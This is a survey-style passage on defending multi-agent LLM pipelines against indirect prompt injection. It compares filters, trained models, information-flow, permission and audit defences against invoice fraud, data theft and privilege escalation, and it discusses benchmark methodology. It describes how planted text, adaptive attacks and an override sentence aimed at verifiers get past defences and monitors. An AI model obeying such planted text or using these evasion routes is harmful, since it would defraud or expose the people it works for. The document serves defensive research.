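*ChannelGuard* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) puts a filter at six points in a pipeline, including the messages between agents, which a filter on incoming mail would miss. The filter scores how similar each sentence is in meaning to 20 typical attack phrases. It blocks the text if the score reaches 0.60. If the score is between 0.42 and 0.60, it keeps only the first two sentences, which could also cut off a caveat at the end of a message.

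The filter made little difference to attacks planted in tool results. It blocked all 30 on each of five models, but without it four of the models never fell for these attacks and the fifth did so twice. The benefit was clearer for instructions in the user's own message, where the attack success rate fell from 80% to 3% on Qwen3-4B and from 77% to 10% on Llama-3.1-8B. The filter hardly helped when the attacker reworded the instruction to avoid the listed phrases. With it, 60% of attacks succeeded on Qwen and 57% on Llama, compared with 63% and 57% without it.

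Hossain and colleagues also recorded what stopped each attack. On their undefended GPT-5 pipeline, Microsoft's cloud filter stopped 54 of 90 attacks, so a company that switched providers could lose protection it didn't know it had. In all these tests, an attack succeeded if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. The study therefore measures whether attacks get through and can't show whether the filter would treat theft differently from fraud.

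In principle, a filter can catch any payload that needs an instruction, since a sentence like "Send the supplier list to this address" is fairly conspicuous. It is less likely to catch a payload that looks like ordinary data, such as an account number in the account field or an onboarding form that names the supplier's own manager as a required approver.

### Trained resistance

Meta-SecAlign is a family of Llama models with extra training to ignore instructions in untrusted text. In INFUSE, the 8-billion-parameter version reduced attack success by 55% compared with its base model, and the 70-billion version by 74%. Each model and its base faced the same 400 combinations of attack and task, and both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The larger base model was slightly more vulnerable than the smaller one, so a safer starting point doesn't explain the better result at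 70 billion.

Training has a practical advantage in a pipeline because it covers every agent that runs the trained model, including agents that read only other agents' messages. But the company must be able to choose its model, and the protection is still probabilistic. At an attack success rate of 7.8%, an attacker who can send many invoices will get through. In Ji and colleagues' smart-home case, a model with the earlier SecAlign training opened the door for a guest, whose order appeared next to the owner's request with nothing to separate them.

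As with prompts, an attack that swaps the account number in an invoice does not require the model to disobey its user. A model that ignores every instruction in the invoice will still read the account number from it.

### Information-flow control

In CaMeL, one model receives only the user's request and writes the full sequence of tool calls, while a second model, which can't call tools, processes the untrusted text. Planted text can therefore change a value but can't add a tool call. CaMeL also has rules about where data may go, much like the secrecy labels described earlier.

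If the finance manager asks such a system to pay a batch of invoices, the plan covers reading, matching, drafting and paying. Text in an invoice can't make the system edit the approver list or email the supplier list, because neither step is in the plan. This holds however persuasive the text is, and no prompt or filter can guarantee that.

The swapped account number gets through because it changes only the value used in a planned payment, just as the attacker's ID replaced the daughter's in Ji and colleagues' test. Secrecy rules don't cover the swap, so catching it takes a rule that the number must come from the supplier register. Kim and colleagues' Prompt Flow Integrity targets this kind of problem, where untrusted text ends up in a tool's arguments. But if every honest invoice also supplies its own account number, every invoice will trigger a warning, and staff will soon click past it.

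The design reduces how many ordinary tasks an agent completes. In *ActGuard*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o-mini. No attacks succeeded, compared with 33.9% without a defence, but the agent completed only 24.7% of its tasks when it was not under attack, down from 67.0%. On AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks that depend more on what the agent finds along the way, CaMeL again allowed no attacks, but it also completed no tasks. The absence of successful attacks on AgentDyn is therefore uninformative, since a system that does nothing useful is easy to keep safe. The researchers had a rival defence to promote, though they used the same settings for every method.

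INFUSE's result looks much worse for this approach. The CaMeL-style control left average success at about 34%, no better than without it. Nguyen and colleagues tested an adaptation rather than CaMeL itself. It keeps the idea of fixing a data-flow policy in advance from the user's request, but applies it as a check on shell commands. They explicitly limit their conclusion to this adaptation.

There are two other reasons not to read the result as a failure of information-flow control. First, the attacks didn't include theft, which is what secrecy rules are best at stopping. Second, the judge counted a run as compromised if the agent acted on the planted text even partially, and the human annotators who checked the judge also counted unsuccessful attempts. An agent whose harmful command was blocked could therefore count as compromised, even though the command never ran. This measure suits defences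 that change the model's behaviour, but it can understate the effect of defences that only stop the consequences.

### Permission control

Permission systems apply the principle of least privilege to each tool call. Progent checks every call against a list of what the task needs and refuses the rest. In the runs by Wang, Gu and colleagues, it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 33.9% to 5.2%, while completion of ordinary tasks with no attack present fell only from 67.0% to 60.8%. But on AgentDyn, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, and 10.7% of attacks still succeeded.

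The AgentDojo results differ by type of work in a way that fits the theory. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed against three defences that restrict tools: Progent; Tool Filter, which removes tools the task doesn't seem to need; and DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan and adjusts its rules during the task.

| Work | No defence | Tool Filter | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
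| Banking | 60.4 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 10.4 |
| Slack | 66.7 | 5.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| Travel | 36.4 | 2.9 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| Workspace | 20.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With all three defences, more attacks still succeeded in banking than anywhere else, although Slack was more vulnerable without them. A likely reason is that many banking tasks need the payment tool, so restricting which tools the agent can use doesn't block the attacker's payment. This is a guess, because the study doesn't separate the attacks by goal.

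INFUSE again tested an adaptation that applied Progent's rules to parts of shell commands. It did not measurably reduce attack success on any of five models, and on three of the four with usefulness figures, the agent completed 64% to 75% fewer tasks. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, attack success rose from 6.5% to 27.1%, which is odd for a system that only blocks commands. An agent whose commands keep failing may try more things, which gives the judge more to flag. Sonnet's rate without the defence may have been artificially low if the spending cap cut those runs short too.

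Permission rules are also hard to apply to a command line, because changing a service account to administrator means editing a text file, as does much ordinary programming. In the invoice pipeline, adding an approver is a separate function, so a rule can forbid it by name while the payment agent is processing invoices. This is the simplest protection against the third payload, and it doesn't depend on detecting the attack.

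#### SEAgent

Ji and colleagues built SEAgent to follow information across several calls and agents. Each tool has labels that record whether it acts on something local, external or physical, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive it is, and whether its output is trustworthy or private. SEAgent keeps a graph of how information has passed between agents and tools, and blocks any call that would complete a forbidden path. One of its rules forbids any path from untrusted external content to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another forbids sending highly sensitive personal data to the email tool.

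With these rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, compared with 39.1% without them. On InjecAgent, an older benchmark with simulated tools, 7% of the attacks aimed at financial harm succeeded against the unprotected agent, as did 22% of those aimed at physical harm and 43% to 46% of those aimed at stealing data. SEAgent reduced all these rates to zero. This is one of the few results that cover data theft and financial harm under the same defence, but because every rate fell to zero, we can't tell which payload SEAgent handles better.

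The zeros also depend on rules that would be hard to use in accounts payable. An invoice is untrusted external content and a payment is a sensitive action, so a rule that stops such content from triggering such actions would block every invoice the company wanted to pay. The company would have to exempt the path from invoice to payment, which lets through the payment to the swapped account and any supplier data hidden in its reference line.

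Ji and colleagues saw a small version of this problem when they tested SEAgent for false alarms on a separate benchmark of ordinary tasks. It raised only two, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would remove the alarms, but it would also let planted text through, because anyone can edit Wikipedia.

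Attackers can also get data past these rules through web requests. The rules cover email and tools that write or execute, but not web requests, which count as reads. The rules are presented as a starting point that users can extend, so a company could add one for web requests, but it would have to identify every such channel itself.

SEAgent does best against the approver payload. A poisoned invoice can't lead to an edit of the approver list, even if the request passes through two other agents, because the path still begins with untrusted content. But SEAgent's rules can refer only to agents, tools and databases, not to users. If a clerk openly asks the payment agent to make her an approver, no forbidden path exists, and an ordinary check on the clerk's own rights has to stop her. There is also less evidence for pipelines than for single agents. Ji and colleagues showed that SEAgent blocks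 the smart-lock attack in one worked case, but they enforced no rules in their larger multi-agent tests, which measured usefulness and cost.

### Auditing an action before it runs

An audit checks whether the user's task justifies an individual proposed action. This is more flexible than a fixed plan, because the task may justify actions that nobody foresaw.

ActGuard has the agent predict, at each step, one to three tools it may need next. If the agent then calls a tool outside that prediction, ActGuard looks for the text responsible. It hides one passage s at a time and measures how much the passage favoured the surprising tool f over the expected tool g:

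Δ(s) = (1/|f|) · log[P(f | H) / P(f | H∖s)] − (1/|g|) · log[P(g | H) / P(g | H∖s)].

Here H is the user's request and everything the agent has seen, H∖s is H without the passage s, and |f| and |g| are the lengths of the tools' names in tokens. If Δ(s) is positive, ActGuard sends the passage to a verifier model. If the agent calls an expected tool, ActGuard instead traces the values in the call, such as addresses and account numbers, back to the passages they came from and sends those passages to the verifier. When the verifier confirms an injection, ActGuard masks the passage and has the agent choose again.

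Adding an approver should trigger the comparison between tools, since paying an invoice doesn't normally involve the approver list. Emailing the supplier list uses an expected tool, but the recipient's address can be traced to the planted text, and the verifier is instructed to flag requests to send sensitive data to outsiders. Removing value tracing raised attack success in one part of AgentDyn from 3.0% to 24.5%.

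ActGuard also traces the swapped account number to the right passage and shows it to the verifier, but then lets it through. The verifier's instructions include a bill that states which account to pay among their examples of harmless text, because this is a normal detail of the task. The rule is reasonable, since the agent couldn't pay bills without it.

On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard reduced attack success from 51.1% to 2.1% and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 35.4% to 47.5%. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, only 5.4% of attacks succeeded without the defence. ActGuard reduced this to zero, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 67.7% to 57.5%.

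#### Text aimed at the verifier

A verifier that reads the attacker's text can also be manipulated by it. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that told any safety auditor to ignore its rules and declare the passage harmless. The sentence did not raise attack success, which fell from 2.1% to 1.6% with GPT-5-mini as the verifier and stayed at 2.3% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. All three models tested as verifiers also recognised slightly more of the planted passages when the sentence was present.

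ActGuard's result is encouraging, but the test used only one blunt sentence, an order to ignore the rules. The verifier looks for such orders, so this one may have made the passage easier to recognise. A more careful attacker would write text that the rules permit, such as a payment detail or a false statement that somebody has already approved the change. Hu's study of lost warnings found that many monitors accept such statements, and ActGuard's test doesn't cover them.

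#### When the user leaves the choice to a document

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case close to the invoice example. A user asks an agent to pay a bill that contains both the real account and an instruction to send an extra fee to the attacker. Both payments use the same tool and take their details from the same document, so a defence cannot tell them apart by checking permissions or the source of the data.

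SIEVE first turns the user's request into a graph of expected tool calls and records where each value should come from. A value may be fixed in the request, come from a named field of an earlier result, or lie somewhere in an earlier result that the software can't read as fields. In the first two cases, ordinary code checks the value without a language model. If the graph requires the account number to come from the supplier register's account field, a number from the PDF fails this check.

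When the code can't settle the matter, SIEVE calculates a score:

S = 0.1 · relevance + 0.7 · need + 0.1 · source + 0.1 · (1 − risk).

All four quantities lie between 0 and 1. A language model rates how necessary the action is for the user's task, and the other three come from simpler measures. SIEVE blocks the action if S is at most 0.5, approves it if S is at least 0.8, and otherwise asks the user.

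SIEVE's weights make an extra fee easier to block than a payment to a swapped account. The fee isn't necessary for paying the bill. If the model rates its necessity at 0.2, the score can't exceed 0.44, and SIEVE blocks the fee whatever the other ratings are. A payment to a swapped account looks necessary because paying the supplier is the whole task. If the model rates its necessity at 1, the score is at least 0.7, however untrustworthy the source and however risky the action, so SIEVE can only approve the payment or ask the user. Asking helps only if the user knows the supplier's real account number or looks it up.

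SIEVE allowed 0.34% of attacks to succeed on AgentDojo, where the user's request usually states what to do. It allowed 5.94% on AgentLure, where the agent must work out the right action from what it reads. The two tests used different DeepSeek models, so the benchmarks alone may not explain the gap. The gap does fit SIEVE's design, because a request that leaves more to a document gives SIEVE less to check the document against. An attacker who controls that document then controls part of the task.

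#### Auditing the operating system

Some leaks are hard to see in a tool call, for example when the call runs a script that sends data out. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a defence that audits individual operations by the agent's processes, such as accessing a file or connecting to a server. A model decides whether the user's task requires the operation, given the chain of programs that led to it and a record of sensitive files the process has touched. Text that an attacker may have written reaches the model only as short, clearly delimited values.

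This defence could catch a script that leaks data when the agent runs it, but not when a colleague runs it later on another machine. It wouldn't help with the swapped account, because at the operating-system level a fraudulent bank order looks like any other connection to the company's bank.

### Coverage by payload

The middle columns of the table below show the effects that follow from each defence's design in the invoice example. The last column gives measured attack success without and with the defence.

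| Defence | Swapped account | Supplier list sent out | Outsider added as approver | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened prompts, marked boundaries | passes if the invoice merely states it | may stop it | may stop it | INFUSE: 58% to 14% and 26%, no theft tested |
| Input filters | passes if the invoice merely states it | may stop it, weak against rewording | may stop it, weak against rewording | INFUSE: 58% to 44%, no theft tested |
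| Trained resistance | passes if the invoice merely states it | may stop it | may stop it | INFUSE: 30% to 8% at best, no theft tested |
| Information-flow control | passes unless a rule fixes where the number comes from | stopped if the rules cover every exit | stopped unless the task includes such a change | CaMeL on AgentDojo: 34% to 0% |
| Permission control | passes, since paying is permitted | passes through any permitted exit | stopped if the task doesn't permit the change | AgentDojo: 34% to 5% (Progent), 39% to 0% (SEAgent) |
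| Action audit | passes if it looks like a normal payment detail | probably flagged | probably flagged | AgentDojo: 34% to 0.4% (ActGuard) |

The swapped account is the hardest of the three payloads for general-purpose defences to stop, even though most studies of pipelines use it. Most benchmark attacks order the agent to do something the user didn't ask for, but a swapped account adds no action, so a defence can bring measured attack success close to zero and still let the agent pay a forged invoice. The same defences look better against the other two payloads because those involve an extra action.

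For the invoice pipeline, three narrow rules would protect more than any single product. The account number must match a register that incoming documents can't change. Messages to outsiders, including payment references, must contain only data that the recipient is entitled to see. The payment agent must not be able to edit the approver list while it handles invoices. Ordinary software can enforce the first and third rules. The second is the hardest to enforce, for the reasons given earlier about tracking what a language model has read. Prompts, filters and training are still worth having because they reduce how often the rules have to stop an attack.

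Some attacks will get through anyway, so recovery matters as well. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines input filtering, action checks and expiring permissions with regular snapshots of the system's state. If a check detects an injection, the system returns to an earlier snapshot and restricts the agent's tools. The combination cut attack success by about 42% on average. The paper's list of six threats includes privilege escalation but not data theft. Rollback can remove an outsider whom an attack added to the approver list, but it can't retrieve a supplier list that has already been sent to the attacker.

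## What evidence would allow defences to be compared

The success rates quoted for the six kinds of defence come from tests with different models, attacks and criteria for success. A company therefore can't use them to work out which defence would best protect its supplier list, or whether the same defence would also work best against a forged invoice. To find out, researchers would have to vary the payload and the defence and keep everything else the same. No published study of an agent pipeline seems to have done this for fraud, data theft and privilege escalation together.

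### A matched experiment

The invoice pipeline would make a reasonable test bed, with a fake bank, a fake mail server and invented suppliers. Every attack would arrive as text in a PDF from a known supplier, at the same place in the document and in the same style of wording. Only the request would change: pay a different account, send out the supplier list, or add an approver. Researchers would run each payload against each defence and against the undefended pipeline. They would also fix the model version, because a provider can update the model during the test.

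Small differences in delivery have large effects. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* varied one factor at a time across its 20 scenarios. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 60% of the time when the injected text was in the first tool result, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. With the position fixed at the first result, success ranged from 25% for a plain request to 75% for text that assigned the agent a new role. If a study put its fraud text in the first tool result and its theft text in the second, it could find a 40-point gap caused by position, not payload.

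Testing a single style of wording isn't quite enough either, because a style may suit some payloads better than others. In the same study, attempts to steal calendar data worked in three of four scenarios with an official-sounding order and in none with a plain request. Attempts to delete data worked in two of four with either wording. Four scenarios are too few to establish a difference, but these results are a good reason to test every payload with each of several styles.

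The user's task matters too. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to summarise a financial report, and the planted text told it to forward the report to a supposed regulator. That action is close to the task, and the attack worked at two of the five positions. In another, the user asked for a thank-you email, and the planted text told the agent to add a hidden recipient. This never worked. In the invoice pipeline, changing an account number is much closer to the usual task than editing the approver list. That is partly a real difference between the payloads, so it would be wrong to remove it completely. But the researchers could test all three payloads during several jobs, such as paying invoices, registering a new supplier and reviewing the list of approvers.

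#### Clean runs

Comparing defences requires a clean copy of each attacked document, such as an invoice, to measure false alarms. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built 38,675 pairs of web pages that differ only in whether the injected text is present. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models tested at detecting the injections, wrongly flagged 14% to 15% of the clean pages.

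Clean runs also show how often a model meets the attacker's goal without an attack. *LongPIBench* (2026) found that an older DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters did so in 9% of code reviews and 2% of email summaries and paper reviews. A 20% attack success rate is weaker evidence of an attack's effect if the model would have met the goal in 9% of cases anyway.

Ordinary invoices are too easy a test on their own, so the clean set should also include honest events that resemble each payload: a supplier that really has changed banks, an auditor who is entitled to the supplier list, and a new approver whom the finance director has authorised. A defence that blocks every edit to the approver list will stop every escalation attack, but it will also block legitimate additions, and only cases like these will show that.

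#### Success and stage records

Each payload needs its own test of success:

- **Fraud:** the fake bank carries out an order to the attacker's account.
- **Data exfiltration:** a server that stands in for the attacker receives at least one real entry from the supplier list, even if an agent has reworded or encoded it.
- **Privilege escalation:** the outsider appears on the approver list at any point. A follow-up invoice then tests whether the outsider can actually approve a payment.

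If a draft with the wrong account number never reaches the bank, or the mail server rejects an email carrying stolen data, the attempted fraud or theft has failed. These near misses are still worth recording, but separately from successful attacks.

The researchers should also log whether the planted text or anything derived from it reached each agent, whether the agent remarked on it, and whether the agent blocked it, changed it or passed it on. Noticing and blocking need separate entries, since the verifiers in RELAY-1 sometimes saw the problem and approved the request anyway. Each entry also needs a time, because an alarm one minute after the supplier list has left is useful for the investigation but doesn't prevent the theft.

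Without such a record, it is easy to misread a low success rate. The depth study also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attack on it succeeded. But in 9 of the 20 runs with the text in the first tool result, Haiku answered without calling any tool, so it never read the text. The study splits the success rate into two parts:

ASR = P(agent reads the text) × P(agent obeys | it has read the text).

For GPT-4o-mini, this gives 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60 at the first position and 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 at the second. Most of the drop comes from the agent reaching the text less often, so it is weak evidence of how well the agent would resist in a job that required it to read everything. The same two factors apply at every handover in a pipeline.

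Detailed logs would be useful to other researchers too. In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) designed a monitor for attacks that spread over several harmless-looking tool calls. They found no benchmark with labelled records of such attacks, so they could only trace five published scenarios through the design on paper.

### How an average can mislead

Suppose the experiment produces these results for two defences, with invented figures:

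| Defence | Fraud succeeds | Exfiltration succeeds | Average if 80% of attacks are fraud | Average if 20% are fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 16% | 34% |
| B | 30% | 10% | 26% | 14% |

Defence A looks better when most of the attacks in a benchmark are fraud, and defence B looks better when most are theft. They tie at 22% when 60% of the attacks are fraud. The ranking depends on the mix of attacks even though the defences stay the same, and the mix in a real benchmark often reflects little more than how many attacks of each kind somebody wrote.

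An and colleagues found such a reversal in the ACIArena tests on MetaGPT, where the sandwich method did far better than AGrail against disruption and far worse against exfiltration.

A company could replace the benchmark's mix with its own estimate of what it faces, and weight each payload by the harm it does:

expected loss = Σ Nₚ · ASRₚ · Cₚ,

where Nₚ is the number of attempts with payload p and Cₚ is the average cost of a success. Suppose it expects eight fraud attempts and two thefts a year, and that a fraud costs £10,000 after recoveries and a stolen supplier list £50,000. Defence A then has an expected loss of £8,000 + £40,000 = £48,000, and B one of £24,000 + £10,000 = £34,000. B is now the better choice, even though 80% of the attacks are fraud.

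These weights are hard to estimate, particularly for data theft, where the harm depends on who ends up with the data. The number of attempts with each payload also isn't fixed, because an attacker who would accept either will use the one that the defence handles worse. For that attacker, the relevant rate is 40% for A and 30% for B. Companies will disagree about the weights, and nobody can recover the separate rates from an average. A study should therefore publish the number of attacks and successes for each payload and let readers apply their own weights.

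Raw counts also let readers calculate both relative and absolute reductions, either of which may be relevant. A defence that cuts fraud from 60% to 30% and theft from 20% to 10% halves both, but it prevents 30 frauds and 10 thefts per hundred attempts at each.

Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) show how an average success rate can hide differences in risk between attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) describes five malicious tasks given to an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ranging from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom note. The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for single tasks varied widely. The file theft rarely succeeded, yet it would do far more damage than the harmless email. Running a malicious script was both easy and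 dangerous.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose fraud really succeeds 20% of the time with one defence and 10% with another. The usual formula for the number of runs needed with each defence is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here z₁ = 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist (the test's power). The result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 ≈ 196, so about 200 runs with each defence and 400 in total. Smaller differences take many more runs to detect, with about 900 per defence needed to tell 20% from 15%.

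Showing that a defence works better against one payload than another takes even more runs. The defence's effect on each payload is the difference between two measured rates, so comparing its effects on fraud and theft involves four rates instead of two. That roughly doubles the variance and therefore the runs needed in each group. There are also twice as many groups, so the total is about four times as large. For example, if a defence cuts the success rate of fraud from 20% to 10% but leaves that of theft at 20%, detecting the difference in effect takes about 450 runs in each of four groups, or 1,800 in total.

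Clean runs need numbers too. It takes nearly 600 clean invoices per defence to tell a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 2%.

Many published results fall far short of this. In the depth study, a helpful-sounding version of the attack succeeded in 11 of 20 runs (55%, 95% confidence interval 34% to 74%). Even the gap between the success rates of an official-sounding order (60%) and a plain request (25%) narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). By the study's calculation, 28 runs of each version would have given 80% power to detect a gap that large.

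The paper's results by payload are weaker because each payload has only four scenarios. Two successes in four give a confidence interval of about 15% to 85%. The paper reports the success rate for file theft at the first position as 50% in one place and 75% in another, a difference of one run. Its list of individual scenarios supports 50%. An observed rate of zero is also uncertain. No successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, or up to 26% if only the 11 runs in which Haiku used a tool are counted.

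#### Repeats and pairs

The formula assumes that every run is an independent test, but repeating the same attack on the same invoice gives much less information than trying a new one. CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have worked in every case. But the average success rate rose only to 80%, so some attacks must fail nearly every time while others nearly always work.

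To correct roughly for the correlation between repeated runs, researchers can divide the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each test case is run and ρ is the correlation between those runs. If they run 20 invoices ten times each and the correlation is 0.5, the 200 runs provide about as much information as 36 independent ones. Repeats are still useful for estimating what a persistent attacker could achieve, but they don't replace a variety of test cases.

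Testing both defences on the same invoices greatly reduces the number needed, because differences between invoices largely cancel out. Suppose again that attacks succeed 20% of the time with one defence and 10% with the other. If the better defence stops every attack that the worse one stops, and half of those that get past it, about 80 invoices are enough. The reduction is smaller if each defence stops attacks that the other misses, which is quite likely when one is a filter and the other a permission rule.

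Writing and checking several hundred distinct, believable invoices would probably take most of the effort, and running the models needn't be the main expense. All 460 trials in the depth study cost about 36 cents, though on two cheap models. A five-agent pipeline on current frontier models would cost far more per run.

### Errors in scoring

A large number of runs doesn't help if the scoring is wrong. In the INFUSE benchmark, Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 41,824 attacked runs, and they checked its verdicts unusually well. Three people labelled a sample of 219 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They concluded that the agent had acted on the attack in 60 runs, and the judge missed 24 of these (40%). The judge also wrongly flagged 13 (9%) of the 151 other runs with a clear human verdict.

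The sample probably makes the judge look worse than it is, because 100 of the 219 runs came from cases on which three AI judges had disagreed. A majority vote of those three judges, which came from different companies, did much better, finding 95% of the compromises that people had marked.

INFUSE's automatic check for concrete evidence and the judge disagreed on 10.8% of all runs. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, only the judge flagged a compromise. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the disputed runs and found that the agent had usually started to follow the attacker's instructions without finishing. In the other quarter, only the automatic check flagged one, mostly because the agent had done something innocent that matched a pattern. The two measures detect different things, so neither is simply wrong, but a comparison between payloads has to use the same one throughout.

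A scoring error that affected all payloads equally would be tolerable, but that is unlikely. A new name on the approver list is easy to see in a log, whereas supplier data in the reference line of a payment is easy to miss. If the true success rate is π, the judge catches a share s of the successes and wrongly flags a share f of the failures, then

reported rate = sπ + f(1 − π).

If a permission change and a data theft each succeed 30% of the time, a study can still report different success rates for them because of errors by the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly counts 9% of failed attacks as successes for both payloads, but detects 95% of the successful permission changes and only 60% of the successful thefts. The study will then report success rates of 35% for permission changes and 24% for thefts. Nguyen and colleagues don't break down the judge's errors by payload, so it isn't known whether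 this problem affects their categories.

If people check enough runs for each payload, the formula can be turned around:

π = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

Evaluators also have to measure the judge's error rates separately for each defence, since a judge that counts blocked attempts as compromises will make defences that work by blocking look worse than they are. An inaccurate judge also makes real differences harder to detect. If it flags 60% of real compromises (s) and 9% of runs without one (f), a true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 5, and detecting it takes roughly four times as many runs.

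Most of this trouble is avoidable in the invoice pipeline, because evaluators can directly check the bank's orders, the attacker's server and the approver list to see what happened. They need an AI judge only for more subjective questions, such as whether an agent noticed something odd.

### Attacks built against each defence

A fixed set of attacks can make almost any defence look good. *A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) used AI agents to screen requests and check answers, and reports that attack success fell to 0% across 400 attack instances. But 200 of those instances were runs with the defence switched off, and 55 of those runs succeeded. The 0% figure therefore comes from the other 200 runs, which reused 55 different attacks. Even for similar attacks, no successes in 55 is compatible with a true success rate of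 up to about 6.5%.

The test was also too easy to separate good defences from bad ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues compared two multi-agent designs with a simple rule-based filter, and all three had an attack success rate of 0%. The filter's rules came from the same collection of attacks used to test it. The two models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, were old and small, and they only answered questions. The paper says that ordinary requests still worked but gives no figures, so a defence that refused everything could have achieved the same result. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who adapt to the defence remain an open problem.

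Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, designed new attacks against each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The attacks work by repeatedly proposing candidate texts, scoring how close each comes to the goal, and using the best to write the next batch. A program can do this, or people can do it by trial and error. In a subset of the tests, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a group of human attackers between them succeeded every time.

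Three of the broken defences resemble the ones that did best in INFUSE, which used only attacks fixed in advance. On AgentDojo, marking the boundaries of text and repeating the user's task had held fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1%, but attacks adapted to these defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from a reported 2% to 96%. INFUSE's results for such defences are therefore best read as evidence of protection against an attacker who doesn't know or care which defence is running.

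Nasr and colleagues warn against using their rates to rank the 12 defences, because they tested each on its own benchmark. Some of the defences also address jailbreaks rather than planted text, and none enforces permission or information-flow rules.

#### Why each payload needs its own adaptive attack

The loop that improves an attack needs a score, which depends on the payload. Tuning an attack to send money to the wrong account does not make it better at getting data out. The obstacles also differ by payload. To pass a check against the supplier register, a fraudster must change the register or make the mismatch look innocent. A data thief can ignore the register and look for an unmonitored way to send data out, while someone who wants to become an approver needs a believable claim of authority. If researchers adapt only the fraud attack and reuse a standard text for the other two, the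 defence will appear worst at stopping fraud because they put the most effort into that attack.

Chen and colleagues built a tool that adapts attacks to particular goals. It starts from injections aimed at browser agents, most of them found on real websites, and runs the agent in a sandbox. If an attack fails, the tool identifies which parts of the goal are missing and rewrites the injection accordingly, without changing the user's task or the rest of the page. The original injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks, while the adapted ones succeeded 79% of the time on average across the agents tested, and 95% at most.

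*AutoDojo* (2026) tested five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on a GPT-4o-mini agent. A cheap adaptive attack succeeded more often against four of them, but not against the permission system Progent, probably because persuading the model doesn't change what Progent's rules allow. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a handmade attack also did no better against Progent, succeeding 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack.

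This second result isn't strong evidence, because the adapted attack did worse than the standard one, and a real attacker would just use the standard attack. In that study, Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed in the Slack environment from 47.5% to 20.8%, and the defended runs needed about 15 times as many calls to the model. Neither study changes the fact that Progent lets the swapped account through because the payment itself is permitted.

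#### Keeping adaptive tests fair

Adaptive testing can be unfair, because a researcher can try harder against a rival's defence. Each combination of payload and defence should therefore get the same number of attempts, and the study should report success rates after, for example, 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Researchers should then try every attack they have found on every defence, because an attack developed against one defence may be the most effective against another. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* offers some support for this. In the public contest it describes, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models and found at least one successful attack on every model. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was much less common.

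The attacks also need testing on tasks that weren't used to develop them. In its earlier evaluation, CAISI developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured them on others. The success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11% for the best existing attack to 81% for the best new one. The new attacks also worked well in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which they weren't designed for.

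### How existing benchmarks compare

The table shows which of these requirements each of five sources of evidence meets. AgentDojo is the oldest and most widely used of the five. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes a version that US government researchers extended, and CAISI's evaluation adds malicious tasks to the same framework.

| Requirement | AgentDojo | ACIArena | INFUSE | Depth study | CAISI |
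|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several agents | no | yes, six systems | no | no | no |
| Payloads | some fraud, theft and changes of access | theft, hijacking, disruption | theft, permissions, altered data and others, but no payments | theft, permissions, deletion | adds theft, running code and phishing to AgentDojo's |
| Same delivery for each payload | mostly | no | no | mostly | probably |
| Defences compared by payload | rarely | yes | no | no defence tested | no defence tested |
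| Clean runs | yes | yes | yes | yes | none reported |
| Test of success | automatic check of the attacker's action | final answer | AI judge and evidence checks | attacker's target appears in a tool call | malicious task completed |
| Record of each stage | no | partly, by position of the hostile agent | full log of one agent | whether the agent reached the text | no |
| Adaptive attacks | only in later studies | tuned against the systems for all three payloads, but not against each defence | no | no | yes, against the model |

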